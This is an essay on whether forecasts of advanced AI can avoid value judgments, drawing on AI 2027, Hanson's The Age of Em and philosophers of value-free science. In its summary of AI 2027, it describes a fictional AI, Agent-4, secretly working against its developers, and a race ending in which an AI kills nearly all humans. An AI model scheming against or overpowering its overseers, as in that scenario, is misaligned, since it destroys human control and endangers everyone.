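# Can forecasts of advanced AI be free of value judgments?

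## What counts as a forecast and what counts as a value judgment

A forecast of advanced AI is a statement about what AI will be able to do, when, and with what effects. Many forecasters present their work as purely descriptive, reporting what they expect to happen and leaving others to decide what ought to happen. A value judgment is a judgment that something is good, bad, better, worse, required or forbidden. Scholars have argued for hundreds of years over whether science should be free of values, as the philosopher Kevin Elliott notes in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*.

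### The case of AI 2027

In April 2025 the nonprofit AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story of how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards, with footnotes and research supplements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

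The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI systems to speed up its own AI research. By autumn 2027 its safety researchers have signs, though no proof, that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A Chinese rival is two months behind. OpenBrain must decide whether to pause, and the story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and in mid-2030 an AI system kills nearly all humans with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pulls back, the US government centralises computing power and brings in outside oversight, and humans keep control of AI, though only a very small group holds that control. Alexander later summed up the likely outcomes as "oligarchy or extinction" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

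Kokotajlo and colleagues say on the front page that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. A footnote adds that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping for a self-fulfilling prophecy. They deny doing this: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!"

Some readers still took it as a call to act. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). On forums where it circulated, one commenter called it an advocacy document whatever its authors intended, and another suggested publicising it so that politicians would press for the slowdown.

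The layout partly explains this. Readers click a green button for one ending and a red button for the other, and the choice represents a decision that real executives and officials can imagine facing. The team wrote the race ending first, without aiming at any particular outcome. They added the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful branch, and they admit that it was harder to write because they were steering towards a good outcome from a difficult start. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Harms finds only the race ending realistic and sees "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other. If Harms is right, the race ending is close to a forecast, while the slowdown ending is closer to a description of what the team hopes will happen.

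There is a logical reason as well. Many philosophers accept what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* calls Hume's Law, after David Hume: no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. A recommendation to slow down needs at least two premises:

1. If the leading company races on, AI will probably kill nearly everyone.
2. That outcome would be terrible, and worse than the costs of slowing down.
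3. So the company should slow down.

The first line is a conditional forecast and the second is a value judgment. Nearly every reader already believes that human extinction would be terrible, and so supplies most of the second line without noticing. The authors can then sincerely deny making a recommendation, even though readers reasonably infer one. How extinction compares with the downsides of slowing down is less obvious. A reader who thinks that losing the race to China would be just as bad can accept the forecast and reject the conclusion.

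### Four kinds of statement

A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, so people can later check it against what happens. AI 2027 has many forecasts in its footnotes. In the copy Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, one is that the AI agents of mid-2025 would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled non-expert scores about 70%. Anyone with the test results can tell whether this was right, whatever they think of AI agents.

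A scenario describes a course of events that its authors present as possible or plausible, not always with a probability. AI 2027 as a whole is a scenario, showing roughly what its authors consider the most likely course (the mode). Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive work, is somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* explains part of the gap. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening, a story of the most likely course leaves out all three. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance of at least one is about 66%. A scenario can therefore be its authors' best single guess and still probably be wrong. The project's *About Us* page describes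 April 2027 as the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. The story splits into its two endings several months later.

A conditional forecast states what will happen if a named condition holds. The AI 2027 team invited sceptics to bet against them, especially on claims of the form "if there's an intelligence explosion in 2027–2028, X will happen". Nobody can settle such a bet unless the condition comes true, which here means a burst of progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. Some readers treat the whole of AI 2027 as conditional. The news outlet Semafor, for example, described it as a prediction of what will happen if AI progress continues unchecked.

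A recommendation states what someone should do. In July 2026 the same group published a second scenario, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". It proposes that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The scenario still contains forecasts. Alexander explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as the group thinks they really would. America's actions therefore depend on a value judgment about which choices are good, while the other countries' responses are forecasts. The scenario is also a conditional forecast that superintelligence would arrive in 2040 rather than 2030 if the two governments acted this way.

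A document can contain forecasts even if its purpose is to recommend policies. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic sent its recommendations for AI policy to the White House's science and technology office. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a passage in which the company wrote that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. This is a forecast, and a reader can check it without agreeing to any of the policies.

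### Facts, values and the words in between

Economists call a statement "positive" if it is about what is or will be, and "normative" if it is about what ought to be. A gloomy forecast that turns out to be false is still a positive statement. A positive statement can also be about people's values. For example, the AI 2027 team predicted that only 4% of people would name AI in Gallup's 2027 poll on the most important problem, which is a claim about other people's value judgments. Someone who says that AI is the most important problem is making a value judgment of their own.

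Epistemic values are standards of good inquiry, such as accuracy, consistency and explanatory power. Non-epistemic values are moral, political or practical; Elliott's examples include public health, justice and environmental sustainability. The value-free ideal, as the philosopher Heather Douglas described it in 2009, excludes only non-epistemic values, and only from decisions about which findings are justified.

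A forecaster who prefers a simple trend line to a complicated one can therefore respect the ideal, as long as the preference serves accuracy. The philosopher Daniel Steel counts a value as epistemic when it helps people reach the truth. Elliott objects that this is clear in principle but gives little guidance in practice, because scientists cannot be sure which of their preferences lead to truth. The AI 2027 team, for example, relied heavily on straight-line extrapolation for 2025 and 2026. They had reasons to trust it, but they could not know in advance whether it would be accurate.

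Some concepts seem to describe and evaluate at once. Philosophers call these thick, and call concepts such as "good" and "wrong" thin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to call an act selfish is normally to criticise it, but also to say that the person put their own interests ahead of others' to some degree. Philosophers disagree about whether the criticism is part of the word's meaning or only a feature of how people use it. The boundary between thick and purely descriptive concepts may also be vague, and "honest" may be a borderline case. In AI forecasts, "misaligned", "takeover" and "catastrophe" may be thick concepts.

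### The stages of a forecast

Forecasters and their readers make decisions at five stages, and values can enter at any of them.

| Stage | What people decide | In AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to forecast | Which events deserve the effort | Superhuman AI, which the authors expect to matter more than the Industrial Revolution |
| Choosing terms and measures | What the words mean and what would count as the event | A "superhuman coder" milestone, with a named judge for a bet on it |
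| Weighing evidence | How strongly the data support a claim | Trend lines up to 2026; for 2027, a pace that could be about five times slower or faster than the central guess |
| Reporting | What to state, how firmly and in what form | A story of the likeliest course, with the research in supplements |
| Use by others | What to do in light of the forecast | Officials, journalists and campaigners draw their own conclusions |

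Almost everyone grants that values belong in the first stage, choosing what to forecast. Nobody can forecast everything, so a researcher has to judge that AI deserves more attention than, for example, football results, and data about AI cannot settle that. Defenders of the value-free ideal can accept this, because a question asked for moral reasons can still have a factual answer.

They can also accept value judgments in how forecasts are used. A minister who restricts chip exports after reading a forecast has weighed security against trade, and that judgment is the minister's. Elliott says that, on the usual interpretation of the ideal, choosing research questions and applying results to policy are both "external" to scientific reasoning.

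The dispute is therefore about whether moral or political values affect a forecast's terms and measures, evidence, and reporting, and not merely its choice of topic. Defenders of value-free forecasting have to show that values do not affect these, or at least need not.

The boundary between forecasts and value judgments is not sharp. Elliott cites the philosopher Kathleen Okruhlik's argument that scientists judge a theory against the available rivals, and that values influence which rivals anyone develops. Suppose that funders who worry about rapid AI progress pay for ten models of it, and nobody pays for a careful model of slow progress. A forecaster who compares the available models fairly may still lean towards rapid progress. This is a serious problem for the claim that a whole field is free of values, but less so for the ideal as a rule for one forecaster, who can at least ask which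 models are missing.

### Whether value freedom is possible, desirable or worth aiming at

People who argue about value-free forecasting are often answering different questions. It is possible only if someone can choose measures, weigh evidence and report results without relying on non-epistemic values. Examples of values influencing research do not settle this. Elliott describes anthropologists who had too little evidence to say whether hunting or gathering mattered more in human evolution, and whose assumptions inclined them towards hunting, supposedly a male activity. The case shows that values affected the research, but not that they had to or should have.

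Value freedom could also be possible but undesirable. A forecaster could avoid most disputed choices by stating only that some evidence suggests AI might possibly outperform programmers one day. Elliott considers a similar statement about a chemical that might possibly cause cancer, and objects that policy makers could do little with it. Hedging this heavily makes a forecast less useful, and deciding how much usefulness to give up is itself a value judgment.

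Whether forecasters should aim for value freedom is a separate question from whether they can achieve it, because a goal can be worth pursuing even if no one will reach it. No forecaster will be perfectly accurate, for example, but trying to be accurate still helps. Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga defended the pursuit of value freedom in their 2023 paper "Sisyphean Science". Elliott counts them among those who accept that values influence science but want to minimise that influence.

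However, the comparison with accuracy may not hold, because a forecaster who deletes every evaluative word may leave the underlying choices unchanged and make them harder to see. Another critic, Matthew Brown, argues that weaker versions of the ideal are really strategies for managing values. Elliott thinks Brown may be wrong in principle but is probably right in practice. Elliott also reports that most scholars working on the subject no longer think the traditional ideal is defensible. Their view counts against value freedom as Douglas defined it, but much less against the modest advice to keep moral and political values to a minimum.

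### Value judgments, biases and conventions

A bias is a tendency to err in one direction, and people detect it by comparing forecasts with outcomes. If a forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of 100 events and only 50 of them happen, those forecasts were probably too high, but nobody could infer the forecaster's values from that result. According to AI 2027, most people, including most experts, underestimated AI progress over the past decade. Someone with no preference about AI could make that error because they have trouble picturing exponential growth.

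A value judgment does not have to bias a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues hope that their scenario does not come true, but this hope biases their forecast only if it shifts their probabilities. The bias is wishful thinking if it makes the scenario seem less likely to them, and overcorrection if it makes the scenario seem more likely. A track record can help to correct such errors, but it cannot show whether the forecasters are right to fear what they predict.

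A convention is a choice people make when they need some answer and several would do equally well. For example, Diego Basch bet the AI 2027 team $100 that AI would not reach the team's superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. That deadline is a convention, because the end of January 2029 would have worked just as well.

Reliability thresholds are harder to classify. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained complained to the team that 80% reliability would be shockingly low for anything fully autonomous, and that some domains, such as cyberwarfare, require at least 99%. The 80% figure is a convention if researchers use it because it is convenient to measure. But someone who uses it to declare an AI system ready to act alone has to decide how much failure is tolerable, which depends on how bad the failures would be.

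Elliott uses "value-laden" more widely, for any concept whose use has social consequences. Many conventions would qualify in that sense, since even an arbitrary cut-off can affect people. Asking how the forecaster would defend the choice is more informative. One forecaster might choose a threshold for convenience, or for an epistemic reason such as better prediction. Another might choose the same threshold because they think missed dangers are worse than false alarms, and only this second forecaster has made a value judgment in choosing it.

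## The view that forecasters can state facts and leave values to the reader

Forecasters who want to keep values out of their work can appeal to a long tradition in social science. On this view, experts work out what will happen, or what would happen under each policy, and everyone else decides which outcome they want. Defenders of the view can accept that forecasters have values, and only have to show that forecasters can set them aside while working out what is likely.

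### From Hume to Weber

Hume's Law is named for David Hume's complaint in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that moral writers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. The reverse inference also fails, since showing that a forecast would be terrible if true does not show that it is false.

The German sociologist Max Weber turned this point of logic into a professional duty. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), he asked lecturers to make "relentlessly clear", to their students and themselves, which of their statements are facts or logical deductions and which are value judgments. He thought intellectual honesty required at least this, even if it made the lecture duller.

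Weber treated whether professors should voice their values at all as a separate question, which science cannot answer because it depends on what universities are for. He wanted professors to keep their values out of the lecture hall, partly because students had to attend and could not argue back. A professor who wanted to change the world could write for the newspapers like anyone else. AI forecasters have no captive audience, so this argument applies to them only weakly. The demand for clear labels still applies, and AI 2027 partly met it with a footnote about its authors' hopes.

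Weber also saw that a speaker can follow the rule and still push a preference, with special force, by "letting the facts speak for themselves". He thought this legitimate in an election speech but abhorrent in a lecture. He preferred openly passionate scholars to cool ones because listeners could allow for the passion. When facts and exhortations come in the same calm tone, the audience cannot tell them apart. A middle position between two evaluations is also no more scientific than the extremes, so a forecaster who recommends a "moderate" pace of AI development has still made a value judgment.

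Most social scientists now reject Weber's ideal. Hammersley (2017) argues that they do so largely because of misconceptions, and that Weber's position is mostly sound.

### How to settle a disagreement

The British economist Lionel Robbins proposed telling facts from values by asking what would settle a disagreement. In an example from his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), two economists who disagree about how much pork people will buy at a given price can settle the question by asking customers or watching them shop, but neither method can settle whether it is wrong to value pork at all.

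Robbins then imagined a committee of Jeremy Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would probably never agree on the ethics of charging interest, but they might well agree on what happens when a state regulates interest rates, "with Lenin perhaps dissenting". If people disagree about ends, Robbins wrote, it is a case of "thy blood or mine", or of live and let live. If they disagree about means, analysis can often help. He wanted to keep questions about ends and means apart so that people could at least agree where agreement was possible.

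Robbins's test classes some claims that sound factual as value judgments. Many economists of the time argued that moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction, because an extra pound means less to someone who already has plenty. Robbins replied that nobody can measure one person's satisfaction against another's. Suppose A has £1,000 a year, B has £2,000, and each insists that they get more from their last pound than the other does. We cannot find out by experiment who is right. Treating them as equally capable of satisfaction is a convention, perhaps a useful one, and Robbins classed it as normative. By this standard, a forecast that AI will raise total happiness contains a value judgment.

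Robbins was just as strict about words of approval and disapproval. An economist may call a policy "uneconomical" if it wastes resources, but not because they dislike its aims. If citizens knowingly accept more expensive bread to secure their food supply in wartime, a wheat tariff is not uneconomical just because it makes them poorer.

Experts can show people what their choices involve, including when two aims conflict. Robbins gave the example of a country that wants both stable prices and stable exchange rates, which it cannot have while conditions change at different speeds abroad. AI 2027 contains a similar conflict. OpenBrain's Chinese rival is two months behind, so a government that wants OpenBrain to pause for six months and also keep its lead cannot get both unless the rival pauses too. A forecaster can point this out without saying which aim the government should give up.

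According to Colander's *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, Robbins believed that the science of economics should avoid value judgments but that political economy, the branch that deals with policy, must include them. Robbins also admitted that economics owes its significance to one value, that people should choose knowing the consequences. Forecasters rely on the same value if they think people are better off knowing what is coming.

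### Why people disagree about policy

Even if facts and values are different kinds of claim, that does not settle how much of a real dispute is about each. The American economist Milton Friedman gave an optimistic answer in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He wrote that positive economics is in principle "independent of any particular ethical position or normative judgments" and is judged by how well its predictions fit experience. Policy advice does depend on positive economics, because it always relies on a prediction about what the policy will do.

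Friedman then ventured that disinterested citizens in the West disagree about economic policy mainly because they predict different consequences, not because their basic values differ. In his example, the minimum wage, both sides want workers to earn a living wage. Supporters predict that a legal minimum will raise pay without putting many people out of work, while opponents predict that the job losses will outweigh the gains. Friedman thought progress in economics could bring the two sides together, whereas people with different basic values can "ultimately only fight".

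Robbins had used the same example to make nearly the opposite point. He was sure that a wage above the market level causes unemployment, but he thought that a society might accept the unemployment to get rid of very low pay, and that economists could not call this a mistake. Friedman's argument therefore depends on people sharing the relevant goals, as well as on a clear line between facts and values. He acknowledged that his view of why people disagree was a factual claim that evidence could overturn.

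This view may hold for some disputes about AI. Suppose one person wants OpenBrain to slow down and another wants it to race, but both want humanity to survive and they disagree only about how likely racing is to kill everyone. Better forecasts would help them a great deal. But if one person would accept a 5% risk of extinction in return for cures for most diseases and another would not, they will still disagree even after they agree on every probability.

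### Forecasts as one input

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes a similar division of labour. Language models did most of the drafting, and humans checked and revised the text. The report calls forecasts "one input into strategic decisions, not the sole determinant". Decision-makers also bring their objectives, available options, constraints and tolerance for risk. A government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently.

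In a made-up example, a forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI disaster if development continues at full speed, and a 2% chance if governments impose a pause. Two ministers both count the disaster as 100 units of harm, so both expect a pause to prevent 8 units. They also agree about which medicines and how much income a pause would delay, but one minister counts that loss as 5 units and the other as 10. The first supports the pause and the second opposes it, and the forecaster cannot say who is right.

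If new evidence raises the 10% to 30%, a pause would prevent 28 units of harm, and both ministers would support it. If the evidence lowers the 10% to 4%, a pause would prevent only 2 units, and both would oppose it. Better forecasts can therefore end a dispute without changing anyone's values, as Friedman hoped, but only if the estimate changes enough.

If forecasters are to supply the facts and ministers the values, ministers need conditional forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how the future would differ under different policies. Someone still has to choose which policies to consider, and a forecaster who never considers a pause in AI development has narrowed the ministers' choice without saying anything false.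 The division of labour therefore works better if ministers can tell forecasters which options interest them.

RAND's researchers do not leave every value judgment to the reader. They decline to say which values should come first, but they advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", and which scenarios are consequential depends on what people mind losing. They also call the possibility of AGI within one to four years "an argument for urgency", which assumes that being unprepared would be bad. Hardly anyone would deny that, but it is a value judgment presented in the same even tone as the findings around it, a mixture Weber warned about.

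### Robin Hanson's world of emulated brains

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has tried to separate facts from values on a scale that few other forecasters have. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes a world dominated by brain emulations, or "ems". To make an em, engineers would scan a human brain and run a model with the same connections on a computer. The em would have the original person's habits and skills, and people could copy it or run it at a thousand times human speed.

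Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and works out what standard theories in physics, computer science, economics and other fields imply about their world. He also assumes, for example, that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign ems beyond small tweaks, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. Where he needs a number, he picks the most likely value or a simple one that makes further analysis easier.

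Once employers can copy a skilled worker for little more than the price of hardware, they can make as many as they can use, and competition among the copies lowers wages. Hanson concludes that when about 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and about 1,000 useful tweaks are available, almost all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of running an em (a brain emulation). Humans cannot earn a living at those wages, so they retire and live off their investments, which grow quickly.

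Hanson bases his estimate of economic growth on two clues, which his colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes in a review on Econlib (2016). The first is that some 3D printers could print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. The second is that farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every week to every month. Hanson settles on one month, at which rate the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

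All of these are conditional forecasts. In *My Questions For Bryan*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked critics to judge him mainly on whether each of his hundreds of forecasts follows from widely accepted theory, given the premises, rather than on how likely or desirable they find the scenario. The premises look less likely than they did in 2016. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power now put AGI in the 2030s, and those forecasts do not depend on emulating brains. This makes a claim about what would happen if ems came first less useful, but does not refute it.

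Hanson also set aside the usual philosophical questions. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he called it fascinating to ask whether an em would be conscious, or whether an em of you would be you, but said he would ignore such questions and ask what would actually happen. He told Caplan that he presents himself "as an expert on facts, not on values".

### Looking for values in the em world

Hanson assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He says he makes such assumptions because they are likely or because they keep the analysis simple, and these are epistemic reasons. A reader might still suspect a political preference, since he could have assumed strict limits on copying instead, but someone can model a competitive market without approving of it. As Robbins put it, "Equilibrium is just equilibrium". Hanson also warns readers that he assumes society will mostly fail to prevent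 outcomes that many people find "lamentable".

The assumption still matters a great deal, because a reader who forgets it may think subsistence wages are inevitable, when Hanson has argued only that they are likely if governments do little to prevent them. How much governments would do is a question of political fact. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying, although it would need surveillance that is hard to manage. Caplan thinks something as simple as zoning rules could slow the em economy. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that his book is mainly about what happens after people have overcome such obstacles.

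In the chapter "Choices", Hanson openly evaluates the em world. He writes that it does well by the standard people usually apply to distant futures, which is how warm and moral the inhabitants are, and by the utilitarian standard of how many creatures find their lives worth living. These could still be factual claims if readers were free to choose another standard. But Hanson also recommends policies, such as speeding up innovation in modelling brain cells and mixing em institutions with human ones, and recommendations don't follow from facts alone.

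In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for the MIT IDE research group, Hanson said "I'm not advocating for this world" and then suggested how to prepare for it. Some of his advice relies only on values that nearly everyone holds. He said people should have assets or insurance to cover their needs, which is good advice for anyone who wants to avoid destitution. But his advice that regulators be ready to allow fast em development nearby assumes that it is better for a region to have ems early. Someone who dreads the em world might want regulators to do the opposite.

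Weber could have accepted a clearly labelled chapter of evaluation, but Caplan complained that Hanson evaluates throughout the book. In a rejoinder on Econlib, Caplan accused Hanson of a "motte-and-bailey" (advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged), saying that Hanson keeps presenting the em world favourably and then protests that he is only describing it. For example, Hanson tells readers who find subsistence wages scary that such wages applied to almost all animals that ever lived, to almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and to a billion people today. Hanson answered that calling a fact "worth remembering" is not the same as telling people not to worry. Even if every fact in it is true, the passage on wages is fairly close to what Weber meant by letting the facts speak for themselves.

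Caplan also made the reverse complaint. In a summary of his view on Econlib, he wrote that the scenario is very bright for biological humans, but that Hanson frightens readers with lurid words such as "sidelined". Hanson may well have both reassured and alarmed people more than the facts justified. But this concerns how readers will feel about his predictions, and does not show that any of them is wrong.

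Caplan objected mainly that Hanson wrote too little about biological humans. He estimated that they got about 2% of the book, and thought an author who was really agnostic about whether ems are conscious would have given them about 50%. Hanson replied that very little happens to humans in the em era. Caplan found this bizarre, since humans become fabulously wealthy people of leisure almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to religion and party politics.

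Neither percentage is neutral. If Hanson had given every individual equal space, 7 billion humans would have received less than 1% of the book, because there are a trillion ems. Caplan's 50% treats humans as a group as equal in importance to all ems together. Hanson also said little about humans because they are marginal to the em world, which makes outcomes for them harder to predict. Still, his interest in ems probably affected the balance. If so, his values influenced his choice of what to forecast, and almost everyone already accepts that values play a role in that choice.

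### Ratings of 2, 5 and 4.9

In June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib to rate three things on a scale from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): Earth as it currently exists, the Age of Em as Hanson describes it, and the Age of Em if it ends in human extinction within a year. Hanson repeated that his personal values should not be relevant to the book's quality, but he answered. He took the question to be about the value of the entire future, with 0 as the worst case and 10 as the best, so he replaced "Earth as it currently exists" with a future in which nobody ever develops ems or any other AI.

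| Future | Hanson's rating |
|---|---|
| Humans continue without AI until they naturally go extinct | 2 |
| Civilisation reaches the em stage and has a decent chance of continuing further | 5 |
| The same, but biological humans go extinct a year later | 4.9 |

On these numbers, reaching the em stage adds 3 points and losing every biological human subtracts 0.1. Caplan replied on Econlib that Hanson had treated human extinction as a minor downside of progress. Caplan thought it would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite number of ems would not make up for it. Hanson objected that a drop of 0.1 is a "HUGE harm" if the total value of the future is huge. He added that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who believe a creature must have the right chemistry to be conscious or to matter morally.

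The ratings are value judgments, but they also depend on guesses about facts, such as how long civilisation would last with and without ems and whether ems would have experiences. Caplan thinks ems would not have experiences. In another Econlib post, he predicted that people would keep ems as slaves and called this "a great outcome" if ems are not conscious, because humans would be rich and safe and the ems would feel no pain. Here readers can judge the predicted future for themselves, since someone who thinks ems can suffer could accept all of Caplan's predictions and still regard that future as monstrous.

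The exchange gives less support to Friedman's view of why people disagree. Friedman could assume that both sides of the minimum wage debate wanted workers to earn a living. Hanson and Caplan, though colleagues and friendly critics, disagree about how bad the end of biological humanity would be. This disagreement would remain even if they agreed on every prediction about wages, growth and cities. It might shrink if they also agreed about consciousness, but forecasters are unlikely to settle that question.

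### Whether Caplan found a value inside the predictions

Hanson then asked Caplan how he would rank Hanson on the facts among tenured social scientists if they had attempted the same task. On Econlib, Caplan put him at the 20th percentile for accuracy and the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts. Caplan thought at least 90% of the details were wrong, because people would choose to copy the most "robot-like" humans, and no standard theory covers whom they would choose.

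Hanson doubted that so much depended on this and challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan picked 23 quotations and lowered his estimate to 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson set aside four: two he believed Caplan had misread, one where they differed over the word "participate", and one Caplan felt unable to judge. Of the other 19, Caplan rejected 12, or 63%. Six of those rejections came from his belief that ems would be robot-like. Without it, he would have rejected just under a third.

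Hanson did this recount himself, so the percentages may be biased in his favor, but the list of disagreements is informative. The two economists disagreed about computer security, where innovation comes from, why cities grow, who would own the wealth, and whether the most productive workers are docile. Evidence can bear on all of these questions. Hanson argued from research on motivation that threats of pain help only with routine physical work. Caplan replied that this research covers workers who are free to quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked quickly in fear of death. Neither argument depends on how much an em's life is worth.

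Caplan identified a hidden assumption when he wrote that Hanson treats ems as being "just as human as you or me", but many of Hanson's predictions do not depend on it. For wages to fall, ems only have to do the work that humans do. Hanson's statement that most ems find it good to be an em assumes that ems can feel content, not merely behave as if they do. That assumption is about minds, not morality, and it supports a value judgment only when Hanson counts the ems' lives in favour of the em world.

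Predictions about other people's values are a harder case, since a forecaster may assume that others feel the same way the forecaster does. Hanson questioned Caplan's confidence about how little sympathy most people would have for ems. Caplan answered on Econlib that people would treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like videogame characters. Someone who thinks ems have no feelings might be expected to believe this. It is still a factual claim, and people's treatment of the first ems would test it.

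Values can also make a forecast less accurate by drawing the forecaster's effort away from some questions. Hanson calls it a reasonable hope that ems will treat humans as people now treat the retired, whom they rarely kill or rob. Caplan pointed out that ems would live through millennia in a single human year. If each em generation had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and about 100 generations passed in a year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered a hope and not a guarantee, but he did not dispute the calculation. An author who cared more about the fate of biological humans would probably have done that calculation first. Hanson's priorities may explain why he examined his answer less carefully, though they did not dictate it.

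Caplan found values mainly in what Hanson chose to discuss and how he presented it. Caplan did not identify a prediction that Hanson could reach only by valuing ems. This is some evidence that forecasters can separate facts from values, although wages and city sizes are easy cases. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who attacked the distinction between facts and values, would expect the separation to be harder with words such as "cruel".

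### Value freedom as something to pursue

Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, offer a more exact way to check whether a value has affected a conclusion. They look for "bifurcation points", where people with different values would draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence. The conclusions must be incompatible, not just different, because people with different interests may study different things. Values that nobody holds do not count either.

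Hanson and Caplan appear to disagree about whether humans are "marginal" to the em world. Hanson says they are, while Caplan argues that nobody would call foragers marginalised if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets. Yet both accept that, in Hanson's scenario, humans are outnumbered, rich and out of work. If Hanson instead wrote that humans do little of the work, and Caplan that they own most of the wealth, they would not contradict each other. Menon and Stegenga similarly argue that a researcher who measures absolute poverty and one who measures relative poverty contradict each other only if both claim to be describing a single thing called poverty.

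They then separate four claims that people might mean by the value-free ideal:

- Science is value-free. Menon and Stegenga think this is plainly false.
- Scientists should act as if science is value-free. They reject this as a pretence that leaves the dominant values unexamined.
- Science should be value-free. They grant that this may be false too, since fully value-free findings might be too vague to guide action.
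- Scientists should act as if science should be value-free. This is the claim they defend.

The last one sounds odd because it means pursuing something that people might not want to reach. Menon and Stegenga compare it to an ideal in Indian philosophy, a state without desire, pleasure or pain. Living that way may not be attractive, but striving for it may make someone more restrained and less distracted.

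They give three reasons to pursue value freedom. It can make science more reliable. Soviet genetics, for example, collapsed after Lysenko rejected Mendel's theory partly because it did not fit Soviet principles. It can also help the public trust science. And it makes policy more democratic, because a few experts with unusual values should not be able to slip those values into the evidence governments use. The democratic argument is especially strong for AI forecasting. Few voters would share Hanson's rating of the harm of human extinction as 0.1 out of 10, but those who disagree should still be able to use his estimate of em wages.

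Forecasters can sometimes work around disagreements about how much confidence a claim requires. Suppose one official would accept a claim at 60% confidence and another only at 90%, and the evidence supports 75%. They will disagree, but if further research raises the figure to 95%, both will accept the claim. Forecasters can also report the 75% and let the officials decide whether to accept the claim, although critics reply that settling on a probability raises the same problem again. If people cannot agree on a probability, forecasters can give a range, and if the range is also disputed, they can list the serious possibilities, though each step makes the forecast less useful as well as easier to agree on.

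Menon and Stegenga accept that their ideal has drawbacks besides lost usefulness. Gathering more evidence takes money and time, and a delay can lead to deaths if people are waiting for a drug. They limit their ideal to the step from evidence to conclusion, so a forecaster can use values to weigh these drawbacks without abandoning it. Weber gave a similar answer to people who complained that facts and values are hard to separate. He agreed, but replied that a moral law still binds people who cannot perfectly obey it.

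AI forecasters can easily follow the advice to replace "marginal" with two separate measures now. Strengthening the evidence is much harder, because nobody can run a trial on the future, and Sarma and colleagues report that the field lacks resolved forecasts to check its methods against. Until the field has more of them, people with different standards of proof will often draw different conclusions from the same evidence about AGI.

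## The view that the words of a forecast already evaluate

A forecaster can replace "marginal" with separate measures of work and wealth only if a word's description can be separated from its evaluation. Some philosophers think this separation is impossible for many ordinary words. If they are right, forecasters who use those words make value judgments even when they are only trying to predict.

Applied to forecasts, their argument has four steps:

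1. People use some words, such as "cruel" and "courageous", to describe and evaluate at once.
2. Nobody can learn to apply these words correctly without grasping the evaluation.
3. Forecasters use such words.
4. So forecasters who use them make value judgments.

Only some forecasts use words of this kind, so the argument covers those at most. A forecast that AI will make warfare more cruel uses one, but AI 2027's forecast that AI agents would score 65% on a test of computer tasks does not. Critics mostly dispute whether the evaluation is part of what words like "cruel" mean, and whether people need to grasp it to use them.

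### From "rude" to "cruel"

The British philosopher Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that evaluations can follow from plain descriptions. In her example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect. Foot thought it inconsistent to accept this description and deny that the act is rude. Calling an act rude condemns it, so a condemnation would follow from a description, contrary to Hume's Law. A forecast could then imply a value judgment even if its wording were neutral. A forecaster who predicts that chatbots will offend customers by showing them no respect would already have criticised the chatbots.

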